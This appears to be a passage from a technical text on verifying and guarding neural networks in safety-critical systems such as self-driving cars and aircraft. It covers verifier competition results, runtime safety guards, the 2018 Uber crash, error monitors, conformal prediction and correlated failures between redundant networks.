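| Task | Inputs | Adjustable numbers | Questions answered | Average time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 13,000 | 186 of 186 | 116 seconds |
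| Power flow | 22 to 402 | 4,000 to 680,000 | 68 of 69 | 10 minutes |
| Small vision transformers | 3,072 | 68,000 to 76,000 | 123 of 200 | 100 seconds |
| Photographs in 100 categories | 3,072 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 160 of 200 | 100 seconds |
| VGG-16, a large image classifier | about 150,000 | 138 million | 18 of 18 | 20 minutes |

The difficulty of verifying a network depends on more than its size. Some of the VGG-16 questions allowed only one pixel to change, which leaves the verifier little to split. Even small transformers are hard to verify because their arithmetic is more complicated. Small networks that serve as safety certificates are much easier, and α,β-CROWN answered all 12 questions about them.

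The power-flow tests were about whether a network's answers would stay close enough to satisfying the constraints for every demand within a range. α,β-CROWN proved that they would in 62 cases and found counterexamples in six. A designer with such a proof could in principle leave out the checker for that range, but checking each answer takes so little computation that the checker is probably worth keeping.

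Verifiers also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 programs, including the winner, gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Some errors are hard to detect. The program ACT reported that all 200 vision transformer properties held, while α,β-CROWN could confirm only 123. ACT may be better at this task, but the task was unlikely to expose false proofs because the α,β-CROWN team, which designed it, had removed most cases with known counterexamples.

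Rounding is another source of error. Many verifiers assume exact arithmetic, but computers round the result of each step, so an output very close to a limit can fall on either side of it depending on the software that runs the network. Engineers who rely on a proof should therefore leave a margin, confirm the result with a second, independently written verifier, and test the network on the computer that will run it.

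### Why robustness around test images does not prove correct perception

Most of the competition's image questions concern small changes to one test image. For example, will the network always give the same label if every pixel may change by up to 2/255 of its brightness range? If a verifier proves that it will, the network is *robust* around that image. The proof covers an enormous number of images, but they all look almost the same.

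When a pedestrian takes one step, many pixels change by far more than 2/255, and the proof no longer applies. One competition task had 100 questions about an indoor robot whose camera could move by distances such as a hundredth of a millimetre. Several programs answered 99 of the questions, but the camera will move much further as soon as the robot starts driving.

Robustness also means only that the label stays the same. A network that labels a child as empty road could be proved to do so consistently. Researchers therefore report *certified accuracy*, the share of test images that a network labels correctly and for which a verifier has proved robustness. One of the competition's networks, which sorts small photographs into ten categories, labelled 83.5% of images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 66.0% for changes of 2/255. A network trained to withstand changes of 8/255 labelled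 57.2% correctly and had a certified accuracy of 35.5%. High ordinary accuracy does not guarantee robustness either. The most accurate of three traffic-sign networks recognised 96% of German signs, but no program proved robustness in any of 45 questions about the three networks, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples in 36.

Faster verifiers would not make up for the lack of a complete specification. The ACAS Xu tables give the required advisory for each combination of six numbers and a previous advisory, but nobody has a table with the correct label for every possible photograph.

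A network that takes images as input can be verified over a few meaningful quantities instead of individual pixels. For a verification competition task, researchers took a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images and connected it to a second network that generates such images. The combined network has four inputs: the aircraft's distance from the centre line, its heading error, and two numbers that vary the surroundings. Several verification tools solved all 60 test problems for this network. Their proofs cover whole ranges of aircraft positions, but only for images that the generator can produce, which may not include conditions such as glare on a wet taxiway.

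## Guarding systems that depend on a network to see

Nobody can prove that a large perception network will detect every pedestrian, so the designer of a self-driving car has to plan for the network missing one. Most of the guards described so far do not help, because they check each command against a description of the scene that leaves out the missed pedestrian.

Bloomfield and Rushby divide such systems into two parts. A perception subsystem builds a *local model* of the surroundings, including the road layout and the positions of other road users. An action subsystem uses the local model to choose commands. Engineers can often verify a guard for the action subsystem because it relies on physics they understand, such as braking distances, but the local model that the guard needs is harder to verify.

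### Guards with and without machine learning

Some guards can build their own local model from ordinary sensors. Suppose a network flies an unmanned aircraft that is safe as long as it stays inside a *geofence*, a permitted block of airspace. A conventional navigation system can locate the aircraft, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back at the boundary. The guard needs only the aircraft's position, so the network's perception errors do not affect the guard. Many robots can work inside a similar "virtual cage".

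A guard for a car in city traffic usually needs machine learning to find pedestrians, so engineers can verify the guard's calculations but not its model of the car's surroundings.

Designers can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the task. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a shuttle bus that runs on an isolated track instead of a shared road. Such a bus doesn't need a sophisticated perception system, so a conventional guard may be enough.

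### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

One well-known rule for checking a car's actions is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed at the driver-assistance company Mobileye. It turns common-sense principles, such as "do not hit someone from behind", into formulas. For a car following another in the same lane, the minimum safe distance is

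d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2b) − v_f²/(2B)

or zero if the result is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The rear car may accelerate at up to a during that time and then brakes at b or harder. The front car brakes at no more than B.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 3 m/s², b = 5 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². The rear car covers 10.4 metres while responding and another 46.2 while braking. The front car needs 25 metres to stop, so the safe distance is 10.4 + 46.2 − 25 = 31.6 metres.

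If the distance falls below this minimum, the rear car has to respond within ρ and then brake until the distance is safe again. The distance must become unsafe before a collision can happen, and at that moment the formula leaves the rear car just enough room to stop. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) formally proves this result.

The proof depends on the chosen numbers. If the front car brakes harder than B, the rear car may hit it. Setting B to infinity would remove this risk, but the rear car would have to treat every moving vehicle ahead as if it were standing still. In the example, the safe distance would rise to 56.6 metres, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues say this would prevent normal traffic flow. They want regulators to choose the values.

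Errors in the local model defeat the rule more completely. If the front car is stationary but the network estimates its speed at 20 m/s, RSS will accept a distance of 31.6 metres when the rear car needs 56.6 metres. The rear car could then hit the front car at almost 16 m/s. If the network misses the front car, RSS has no distance to check and permits the rear car to accelerate.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing errors separately from the rule. They propose detecting each object with at least two independent subsystems, and argue that about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would then be enough to validate a target of one fatality per billion hours. Their argument depends heavily on the subsystems being independent.

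### Seven ways to arrange the guards

Bloomfield and Rushby compare seven architectures. They call a system *assured* if engineers can justify strong confidence that it meets its safety target. In the table, an *action guard* is a conventional program that checks commands against a local model built by AI. A *backup guard* is also a conventional program, but it has its own simple sensing.

| | Perception | Guards | Can engineers assure the whole? |
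|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One AI system | None | No |
| 2 | One AI system | Backup guard | Yes, if the backup covers the hazards |
| 3 | One AI system | Action guard using the same local model | No |
| 4 | One AI system | Action guard using the same local model, and backup guard | Yes, because of the backup |
| 5 | Two different AI systems, each with its own local model | Action guard using the second local model | No |
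| 6 | Two different AI systems that build one local model together | Action guard using the joint local model | Only weakly |
| 7 | Two different AI systems that build one local model together | Action guard using the joint local model, and backup guard | Yes, because of the backup |

An aircraft with a geofence fits architecture 2, and a car with RSS alone fits architecture 3. Every architecture with a "yes" has a backup guard that works without machine learning. The action guard in architectures 4 and 7 is meant to make the backup intervene less often.

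Architecture 5 should prevent some accidents that architecture 3 would not, because the guard will stop the car if the second perception system detects a pedestrian that the first misses. Bloomfield and Rushby's verdict may therefore look harsh, but they are judging the evidence for safety, and nobody can show how rarely both systems will miss the same pedestrian.

Some scenes are difficult for any system, so two systems are unlikely to miss pedestrians independently. If they did, and each missed one pedestrian in 10,000, both would miss the same pedestrian only once in 100 million. In one San Francisco accident, a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi, which dragged the person several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any test set would have included such a case, and add that developers seem to keep finding new difficult cases however many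 they collect.

Architecture 6 rates slightly better because its perception systems can correct each other's errors before the guard uses the result. But combining them can also introduce new errors.

### The 2018 Uber crash

On 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had converted into a self-driving test car killed a woman who was walking a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had lidar, radar and cameras, and its software combined their data to classify each object. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* describes how the software predicted where an object would go:

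- It gave the object a likely goal based on its class. For example, a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane.
- It also used the object's previous positions, but discarded them whenever the classification changed.
- It gave objects in the class "other" no goal and treated them as stationary.

The table shows what the software made of the woman as she crossed.

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
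|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None; not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
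| 1.2 | Bicycle | Collision imminent |

The car was travelling at about 45 mph. Within Uber's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake, it needed about 42 metres to stop, a distance it covered in 2.1 seconds at that speed. Not counting any processing delay, the car could therefore have avoided the collision by braking within about 3.5 seconds of the first detection.

Bloomfield and Rushby blame the way the software combined its sensors, giving priority to one and then another. This explains the first change, from radar to lidar. But the NTSB attributes the later classifications to the lidar, so discarding the woman's previous positions seems to have mattered more. Those positions would have shown that she was moving steadily towards the car's lane, however the software classified her.

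An action guard using the same local model would probably not have saved her. The model included her throughout, but with the wrong predicted path, so the guard would have detected nothing to avoid until the last moments.

Uber was also worried that false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres, so when the software detected an emergency, it delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. If full braking could not prevent a collision, the software would only sound a warning and slow the car gradually. The Volvo's own emergency braking was switched off during the tests. According to the NTSB's final report, the operator, who was supposed to be the last safeguard, was streaming a television show and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact.

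Uber later changed the software to keep an object's previous positions. According to Fortune (2019), the company told the NTSB that the new version would have started braking more than 4 seconds before the impact. This is Uber's own estimate for a scene that its engineers had already studied in detail, so it is weak evidence of how the software would handle a different one.

### Perception Simplex: checking that something is there

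A car can avoid an object without knowing what the object is. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a backup guard that relies on this and does not need a neural network. The guard only has to find how far away an obstacle is and which part of the road it blocks. As in the original Simplex, a complex component handles normal operation, and the guard intervenes when a simpler component finds a problem.

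The guard uses a rotating lidar with lasers stacked vertically:

1. Each laser measures the distance to the first surface it meets.
2. A program calculates the slope between neighbouring points, from the nearest upwards. The slope is about 0° on a flat road and 90° on an upright surface.
3. If the slope changes by more than 10° from one point to the next, the program marks an obstacle.
4. The guard compares its obstacles with the network's list of objects. If one is missing from the list and the car could hit it before stopping, the guard applies the brakes.

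Because this is ordinary geometry, Bansal and colleagues could work out how tall an obstacle must be for the program to detect it at each distance. That gives a maximum safe speed. If the program always detects the obstacle early enough to leave a stopping distance D, the delay is L and the brakes achieve a, the speed v must satisfy

vL + v²/(2a) ≤ D

In the simulation, the obstacle was 0.75 metres tall, the delay was 0.01 seconds and the brakes achieved 7.5 m/s². The highest safe speed was 17.71 m/s, or about 40 mph, which corresponds to a stopping distance of only 21 metres. The lidar had a range of 100 metres, but its 32 beams are too far apart at long distances to guarantee detecting the obstacle. By the same analysis, the denser 64-laser lidar on Waymo's cars detects obstacles half a metre tall out to its full range of 75 metres.

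The assumed delay was too short. In the slowest measured cases, detection took 0.038 seconds and the remaining checks took 0.010 seconds. Using the total of 0.048 seconds lowers the speed limit to about 17.4 m/s. If the guard also had to wait 0.1 seconds for a new lidar scan, the limit would be 16.7 m/s.

Bansal and colleagues tested the detector on recordings from Waymo's cars in 16 scenes with clear weather. The recordings contained 7,565 instances of an obstacle that posed a collision risk, and the detector handled 7,402 of them correctly according to an automatic comparison. The researchers inspected the other 163 by hand and blamed inaccurate labels in the data for 153. In the remaining 10, the detector had split one vehicle into two parts. They concluded that the detector had not missed any of the obstacles.

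This is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than 7,565 independent tests would be, because the same vehicle appears in many consecutive frames and the researchers judged the doubtful cases themselves.

They also simulated a car approaching a stationary vehicle that the network had missed. At starting speeds below the limit, the guard did as well as immediate full braking. Above the limit, it led to more collisions, as the theory predicts.

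The guarantee has several conditions:

- **The obstacle must be tall and wide enough.** At 75 metres, Waymo's lidar needs a width of about 17 centimetres.
- **The lidar beams must return.** Smoke, rain and very dark or transparent surfaces can prevent this. Bansal and colleagues estimate that the range falls to a tenth in haze and a hundredth in dense fog. For the simulated lidar, haze would reduce the speed limit to about 12 m/s. In dense fog its range would be 1 metre, which is less than the 3.9 metres at which its lowest beam reaches the road, so there would be no guarantee at any speed.
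- **The obstacle must be stationary or moving away.** The guarantee does not cover a pedestrian walking into the road.

Another gap is that Perception Simplex brakes only for obstacles missing from the network's list. Bansal and colleagues cite the Uber crash as one of four fatal crashes in which the automation missed or ignored an obstacle. But Uber's software was tracking the woman until the impact, so Perception Simplex would probably have found her on the list and not braked. A guard that brakes for everything in the car's path, listed or not, would close this gap, but it would also brake more often.

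### Synergistic Simplex: letting the guard use the network

Perception Simplex cannot detect lane markings, so it may stop the car for an obstacle in the next lane. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan et al., 2026) uses two connections between the guard and the network to try to reduce these false stops.

The first connection sends lane positions from the network to the guard. If an undetected obstacle is in the car's own lane, the guard brakes as before. If it is in a neighbouring lane, the guard only releases the accelerator, and it ignores obstacles further away. The second connection lets the guard send the network the obstacle's position and request a new plan before overriding a command. If the new plan passes the guard's check, the car follows it.

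The team tested the lane information in a driving simulator. They made the network miss an obstacle by replaying commands recorded on an empty road, and ran each arrangement 10 times.

| | Collisions, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle near the car's lane |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex, lane information only | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

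Neither guard allowed a collision in the second test. Perception Simplex stopped the car unnecessarily in nine runs out of ten, and Synergistic Simplex did so in three. When the car completed the route with Synergistic Simplex, it took about 15 seconds, compared with 10.5 seconds with the network alone.

The driving network in this simulator could not accept new constraints, so the researchers tested replanning separately in another simulator. In that test, the car completed 29 of 39 routes that had an obstacle in its lane, because it sometimes changed lanes before the guard had to brake. Nobody has yet tested both connections together.

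Letting a guard use a network's output normally defeats the purpose of having a guard. Bansal and colleagues argue that the guard can use lane detection's output here because lane detection and obstacle detection do not depend on each other's results. If only obstacle detection fails, the guard still has correct lanes and still works. They prohibit the guard from using any output that obstacle detection relies on, because one error could then make both fail. They also assume that obstacles are stationary, sensors do not fail and lane detection is correct, which they compare to assuming that the brakes work.

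That comparison is weak. Engineers have far better evidence for brakes than for lane detection by a network. The two functions may also fail together, because they use the same sensors and, in the tests, were part of the same network. Low sun could hide both a lane marking and a stopped car, which would be a common-cause failure.

The team's formulas show how much this matters. Suppose lane detection and obstacle detection have both failed. The lane error alone has a 10% chance of making the car's behaviour unsafe, and the missed obstacle alone has a 50% chance. Without a guard, the combined chance is 55%. Perception Simplex lowers it to 10% because it still catches the obstacle. Synergistic Simplex lowers it only to 32.5% if the lane error also has a 50% chance of misleading the guard. Bansal and colleagues accept this loss because neither design guarantees safety when lane detection fails.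 They assumed that lane detection worked in every test run, so their tests do not show how often both functions fail at once.

### Separate sensors and narrower operating domains

Giving the guard its own sensors removes some causes of failure that it would otherwise share with the network. A radar may detect a stopped car that low sun hides from a camera. If separate sensors cost too much, the guard can run different software on the same ones. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest that this software could ignore the type of each object and surround it with a generous safety margin. They think the resulting simpler model of the surroundings may be more trustworthy, but say that this is difficult to demonstrate. The guard's model and the main system's model will also sometimes disagree when nothing is wrong, which causes false alarms.

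Perception software could also use its existing local model to predict the next sensor data and investigate large errors, instead of building a new model from each set of data. If a car ahead suddenly disappeared, the software would check whether something was hiding it, such as a white truck that is hard to see against pale clouds. This would make the software less likely to lose track of an object that had been in view for several seconds. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the approach but expect it to justify only modest confidence.

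Engineers can also narrow the conditions that each guard has to handle. Forward radar with emergency braking may suit dense traffic, while a motorway needs a guard that detects hazards further ahead and reduces speed earlier. Bloomfield and Rushby propose, as an eighth architecture, several backup guards, each for a very narrow operating domain called a *micro-ODD*, and a detector that selects the right one. The detector is part of the safety function, because selecting the dense-traffic guard on a motorway could make the car brake too late. Engineers would have to assure the detector, but telling a motorway from a city street is much easier than finding every pedestrian.

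### When crude guards brake too often

The main objection to simple backup guards is that they intervene too often and too harshly. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) explain why in *Models are Central to AI Assurance*. A guard may react to a false alarm, or to an obstacle that the car's planned path already avoids. It may brake hard when slowing down earlier would have been enough. Unnecessary interventions are also dangerous because sudden braking can cause a rear-end collision.

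Such guards also miss many kinds of accident. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a US study that sorted accidents with human drivers into 37 categories, only some of which are forward collisions. They also report tests in which automatic emergency braking had some effect on rear-end collisions but none on sideways collisions at junctions. A guard may not need to identify every type of accident, because a car has only a few possible emergency responses, mainly braking and swerving, but it still has to detect the danger and choose the right response.

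Bloomfield and Rushby address the excessive braking by adding an intermediate layer, as in architectures 4 and 7. Nuclear plants already have one. A control system runs the plant, a limitation system corrects it if it strays from its normal range, and a shutdown system acts only if both fail to keep it safe. For cars, they give the example of a cardboard box on the road. The main network recognises the box and prepares to drive over it. The backup guard would detect an obstacle without identifying it and brake hard. An intermediate system with its own perception could detect an unidentified object much earlier and change lanes.

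The intermediate system can use machine learning because the safety argument does not depend on it. Suppose the main network alone would trigger the backup once every 100 hours. If the intermediate system resolves 95% of those situations, the backup will brake once every 2,000 hours. Ordinary testing can support a claim of 95%, but it could never show that the system misses only one pedestrian in a billion.

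This works for real obstacles. If the backup's lidar detects an object that is not there, the other systems have nothing to avoid, and the car will brake anyway. The backup therefore intervenes at least as often as these false detections occur. The main network also has to allow for the backup's settings. It may have to reject a safe gap in traffic because entering it would trigger the brakes, so the car drives more cautiously than its own perception requires.

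## Detecting when a network's output is unreliable

A network can estimate an aircraft's position from where the runway appears in a camera image. If it places the runway 20 metres too far left, the estimated position is still plausible for a landing aircraft, so checking it against physical rules does not reveal the error. A monitor can only look for signs that often accompany errors, such as a faulty sensor, an unusual image, high uncertainty in the network's output or a different result from a second network. All such monitors miss some errors and raise some false alarms.

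### Checking the sensor data

The simplest checks happen before the data reach the network. A conventional program confirms that each reading arrives on time, has the right format and lies within the possible range. It can also compare successive camera images. Random noise makes every real image slightly different, so two identical images in a row suggest that the camera has frozen.

These checks catch late, missing and impossible data, but they miss wrong data that look plausible, such as a pressure reading that is 10% too low, and correct data that the network misreads. Comparing several sensors reveals some of the plausible but wrong readings. *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) warns, however, that the comparison may fail if one cause degrades several sensors, or if software delays or corrupts the data before the system combines them.

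### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

An out-of-distribution detector estimates how much an input differs from the training examples. A simple one measures an image's brightness and rejects the image if almost no training image was as bright or as dark. Other detectors record the values inside the network for each training image. Some of these measure how far a new image's values are from the nearest recorded ones, while others draw boxes around the recorded values and reject any image whose values fall outside them.

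These detectors assume that the network is right about familiar inputs and wrong about unfamiliar ones. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) tested this assumption by simulating a perfect detector, which rejected every unfamiliar image and accepted every ordinary one, on 54 combinations of ordinary and unfamiliar test images. When the unfamiliar images showed new kinds of object, the detector still missed more than 7% of the network's errors in most combinations, because the network also misclassified some ordinary images. It missed more when the unfamiliar images were altered versions of ordinary ones.

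A detector that perfectly identifies changed inputs can also reject many correct answers. In one example, brightening the images reduced the network's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%. A detector that rejected all the brightened images would discard about four correct answers for every wrong one.

Guérin and colleagues therefore want researchers to score monitors by the errors they catch. When they scored six real monitors this way, the ranking changed. The box method caught the largest share of errors, which the usual scores had not shown. Its share rose from 75% to 77% when they drew the boxes using only the training images that the network had classified correctly.

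### Three monitors for a runway detector

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, scored monitors this way on a small network that finds runways in synthetic images. They used three monitors:

- The operating-domain monitor compared the aircraft's position and angles with six limits, such as a distance of 0.08 to 3 nautical miles. It assumed that separate sensors would supply these figures.
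- The unfamiliar-input monitor measured each image's brightness, colour saturation, amount of detail and number of edges. It rejected the image if any of these was extreme compared with the training images.
- The model-error monitor drew boxes around values from the network's last layers, using only correct detections.

The table gives the results as percentages of 2,212 test images. The last column is calculated from the others.

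| Monitor | Errors stopped | Errors missed | Correct outputs rejected | Error rate in accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2 |
| Operating domain | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6 |
| Unfamiliar input | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9 |
| Model error | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7 |

Together the monitors stopped almost half of the errors, but largely by rejecting 41% of the images. Rejecting the same number at random would have left errors in 12.0% of the images, not much more than the 10.5% that the monitors left. The operating-domain monitor is expected to reject some images that the network reads correctly, because it has to reject any image from outside the approved conditions.

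Results on damaged images varied widely. When Dario and colleagues added mild random noise, the unfamiliar-input monitor stopped every error, but only by rejecting 99.8% of all images. With a moderate frosted-glass blur, it missed 85% of the errors. The researchers conclude that these monitors reject too many correct outputs for safety-critical systems.

### Training a monitor on the network's failures

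If developers have a large set of labelled images, they can train a monitor to recognise the network's failures. Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026), in *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, ran a person detector on about 64,000 photographs and labelled each one by whether the detector had missed anyone. Their monitor compares the detector's internal values with a description of the same image from DINO, a general-purpose vision network. It converts each into a list of 64 numbers. Training makes the two lists similar when the detector has found everyone and different when it has missed someone.

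The monitor was set to reject 5% of the photographs in which the detector had found everyone. The detector found 64.3% of the people in all the test photographs, and 84.5% of those in the photographs that the monitor accepted. Three methods for detecting unfamiliar inputs, used in place of the monitor, raised the figure only to between 65.1% and 65.5%. The comparison is somewhat unfair because these three had no examples of failures to learn from, but a simpler monitor trained on the same labels as the first reached only 69.1%.

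The gain shrank on images unlike the training photographs. In rain, snow and fog, the monitor raised the share of people the detector found from 66.1% to 71.4%. Across six kinds of unusual image, including cartoons and tattoos, the average rose from 29.1% to 34.2%. Even on ordinary photographs, the detector missed 15.5% of the people in images the monitor accepted. Some of the improvement may come from rejecting crowded scenes, where the detector is more likely to miss at least one person.

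### Confidence and other uncertainty estimates

Most classifying networks give a confidence score with each answer, and the simplest uncertainty monitor rejects answers with low scores. Since a wrong answer can also get a high score, engineers often measure how much the answer varies instead. They can train several networks from different random starting weights, called an ensemble, and compare their answers. With Monte Carlo dropout, they run one network many times on the same input and switch off a random selection of its units each time. If 20 runs place the edge of a runway within a metre of each other, the estimated uncertainty is low, but if the results spread over 15 metres, the monitor rejects them.

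Both methods catch many ambiguous inputs and cases that the network has learned poorly. They miss errors that every run repeats.

Confidence scores are also a poor guide to missed objects, because an object the network has not found has no score. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) tested whether the highest score in each lidar scan could predict that a detector had missed something. When set to catch 95% of the scans with a missed object, this monitor also rejected 95.7% of the scans without one, which is slightly worse than chance. The paper suggests that scans with many objects are more likely to contain both a missed object and a very confident detection.

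### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* turns a network's estimate into a range that contains the right answer with a stated probability. It needs calibration examples that the network was not trained on.

Suppose a network estimates the distance to an obstacle, and engineers want a range that is right 90% of the time:

1. They run the network on 19 calibration examples and write down the size of each error.
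2. They sort the errors and take the 18th smallest. Suppose the two largest are 1.4 and 2.6 metres, so the 18th is 1.4.
3. In service, they add and subtract 1.4 metres from each estimate. If the network estimates 12 metres, the range is 10.6 to 13.4, and a guard can use 10.6 to decide when to brake.

This works because a new error from the same conditions is equally likely to take any of the 20 places in a ranking with the 19 old ones, so it has an 18/20, or 90%, chance of taking one of the lowest 18. In general, with n calibration examples and an allowed error rate of α, engineers take the error in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. The method works even if the network is inaccurate, but the ranges will then be wide.

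The 90% is an average over data like the calibration data, so an individual range can have a lower chance of being right. Suppose 90% of driving is by day, when the ranges are right 95% of the time, and 10% is at night, when they are right 45% of the time. The average is 90%, but most of the ranges at night are wrong. If the car later drives mainly at night, the average will drop well below 90%.

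The guarantee is also an average over possible sets of calibration examples. With only 19 examples, there is about an 8% chance that the engineers' set will give ranges that are right less than 80% of the time. A larger set reduces this variation. Very strict targets also require large sets. A 99.99% range needs at least 9,999 examples, and with exactly 9,999, the range is as wide as the largest error among them.

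In the example, the range is always 1.4 metres either way, so the guard cannot use it to identify difficult inputs. Engineers can fix this by dividing each calibration error by the ensemble's spread for that example, calculating the range from these scaled errors, and multiplying it in service by the spread for each new input. The range then widens when the networks disagree, and a monitor can reject the estimate if the range is too wide to act on. This method still gives no range for a pedestrian the networks fail to detect.

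### Do independently built components fail independently?

If two networks give different answers, at least one of them is wrong. If they agree, the more often they make the same mistake, the less reason there is to trust their answer.

In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether independently written versions of a conventional program fail independently. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 programs that decided whether to launch an interceptor at a missile, all to the same specification. Knight and Leveson ran each program on a million inputs. Twenty-three programs failed on fewer than one input in a thousand, and six of those never failed. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as independent failures would have produced. Some inputs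 were harder than others, and different programmers made mistakes on the same ones.

Neural networks have further reasons to fail together, since they often learn from the same images and labels. Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, describe the effect with the correlation ρ between two networks' errors, which is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the networks always fail together. If each network fails with probability p, both fail with probability

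p² + ρp(1 − p)

In the earlier example, two networks each miss one pedestrian in 10,000. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same pedestrian once in 100 million. With ρ = 0.01, this happens about once in a million, or 100 times as often. With ρ = 0.6, it happens 6 times in 100,000, so the second network catches only 40% of the first one's misses.

Gottschalk and colleagues measured the correlation for pairs of small networks that classified handwritten letters or small photographs. The last column of the table shows the formula applied to their results.

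| Task | Training data | Error correlation | Average error rate | Both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters | Shared | 0.71 | 8.9% | 6.5% |
| Letters | Separate | 0.57 to 0.58 | 10.3% | 6.4% |
| Photographs | Shared | 0.73 to 0.74 | 27.8% | 22% |
| Photographs | Separate | 0.65 to 0.66 | 33.8% | 26% |

Training the two networks on separate data lowered the correlation but also made them less accurate. For letters the two effects cancelled out, but for photographs both networks were wrong more often than before. Giving the networks different architectures made almost no difference.

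Gottschalk and colleagues showed networks the same three-dimensional digits from different directions, as a stand-in for different sensors. This reduced the correlation between their errors more effectively, but the errors were still far from independent. A camera and a radar differ much more than two views of a digit, so the benefit of real sensors may be larger. However, showing that the correlation is low enough takes about as many test cases as testing the whole system directly.

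Large language models also share errors, even when they come from different families. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge the same claims. Pairing models from different families reduced the error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the models' judgements, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models have more strongly correlated errors, so agreement between models may not become better evidence of correctness as they improve.

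### What voting can recover

A designer with several networks also has to choose how to combine their answers. *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (Nagao and Machida, 2026) gives the example of two detectors looking at a person, a bicycle and a dog. Both find the person, one finds the bicycle and neither finds the dog, so no voting rule can recover the dog. The system gets two of the three objects if it accepts anything that either detector finds, and one if it requires agreement.

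Accepting every detection misses the fewest objects but passes on every false one. A majority vote removes many false detections, but it can also outvote the only network that is right. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports an extreme case with 15 language models. For 98.4% of the questions, at least one model answered correctly, but the majority vote was right on only 84.3%, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

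Designers can measure how much voting improves accuracy. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) divides the actual improvement by the improvement that independent failures would give. If three programs are each right 90% of the time and fail independently, a majority vote is right 97.2% of the time, a gain of 7.2 percentage points. If the actual vote is right only 93% of the time, it achieves 3 of those 7.2 points, or about 42%.

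### Setting the threshold

Most monitors produce a score, and the designer trades missed errors against false alarms by choosing the threshold at which the guard acts.

Yatbaz and colleagues report this trade-off in detail for their main monitor. The monitor summarises values from inside a lidar detector over four scans and estimates whether the detector has missed a road user in a strip 50 metres long and 11 metres wide in front of the car. The test data contained 6,019 scans, two per second, and the detector had missed something in 918 of them. The counts below are calculated from the published rates.

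| Failures caught | Failures missed | False alarms | False alarms per minute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 459 | 1,219 | 24 |
| 80% | 184 | 2,561 | 51 |
| 90% | 92 | 3,275 | 65 |
| 95% | 46 | 3,872 | 77 |

If the monitor misses a failure, the car continues as if the road user were not there. The effect of a false alarm depends on how the guard responds. If it brakes hard, false alarms would make the car unusable even at the least sensitive setting. If it only slows the car slightly, the car would still be slowing down most of the time. Yatbaz and colleagues offer the monitor as an additional signal that takes little computation, and do not claim it can ensure safety by itself.

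For a better monitor, the designer can use the same kind of table to choose a setting. Raising the setting from 80% to 90% catches 92 more failures and adds 714 false alarms, or about 8 for each extra failure caught. Raising it from 90% to 95% adds about 13 false alarms for each extra failure caught. If a missed failure is as bad as 10 false alarms, 90% is the best of the four settings.

The designer can also make the guard wait for two alarms in a row. This removes brief false alarms, but at two scans per second it adds half a second to the guard's delay, so the car needs a longer distance to stop.

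The driving monitor in *Taming Silent Failures* (2025) raised no false alarms in 100 normal scenarios and missed two failures in the other tests. By the rule used earlier for failure-free testing, 100 scenarios without a false alarm show only that the false-alarm rate is below about 3% per scenario. If each scenario lasted a minute, a 3% rate would mean almost two false alarms an hour.

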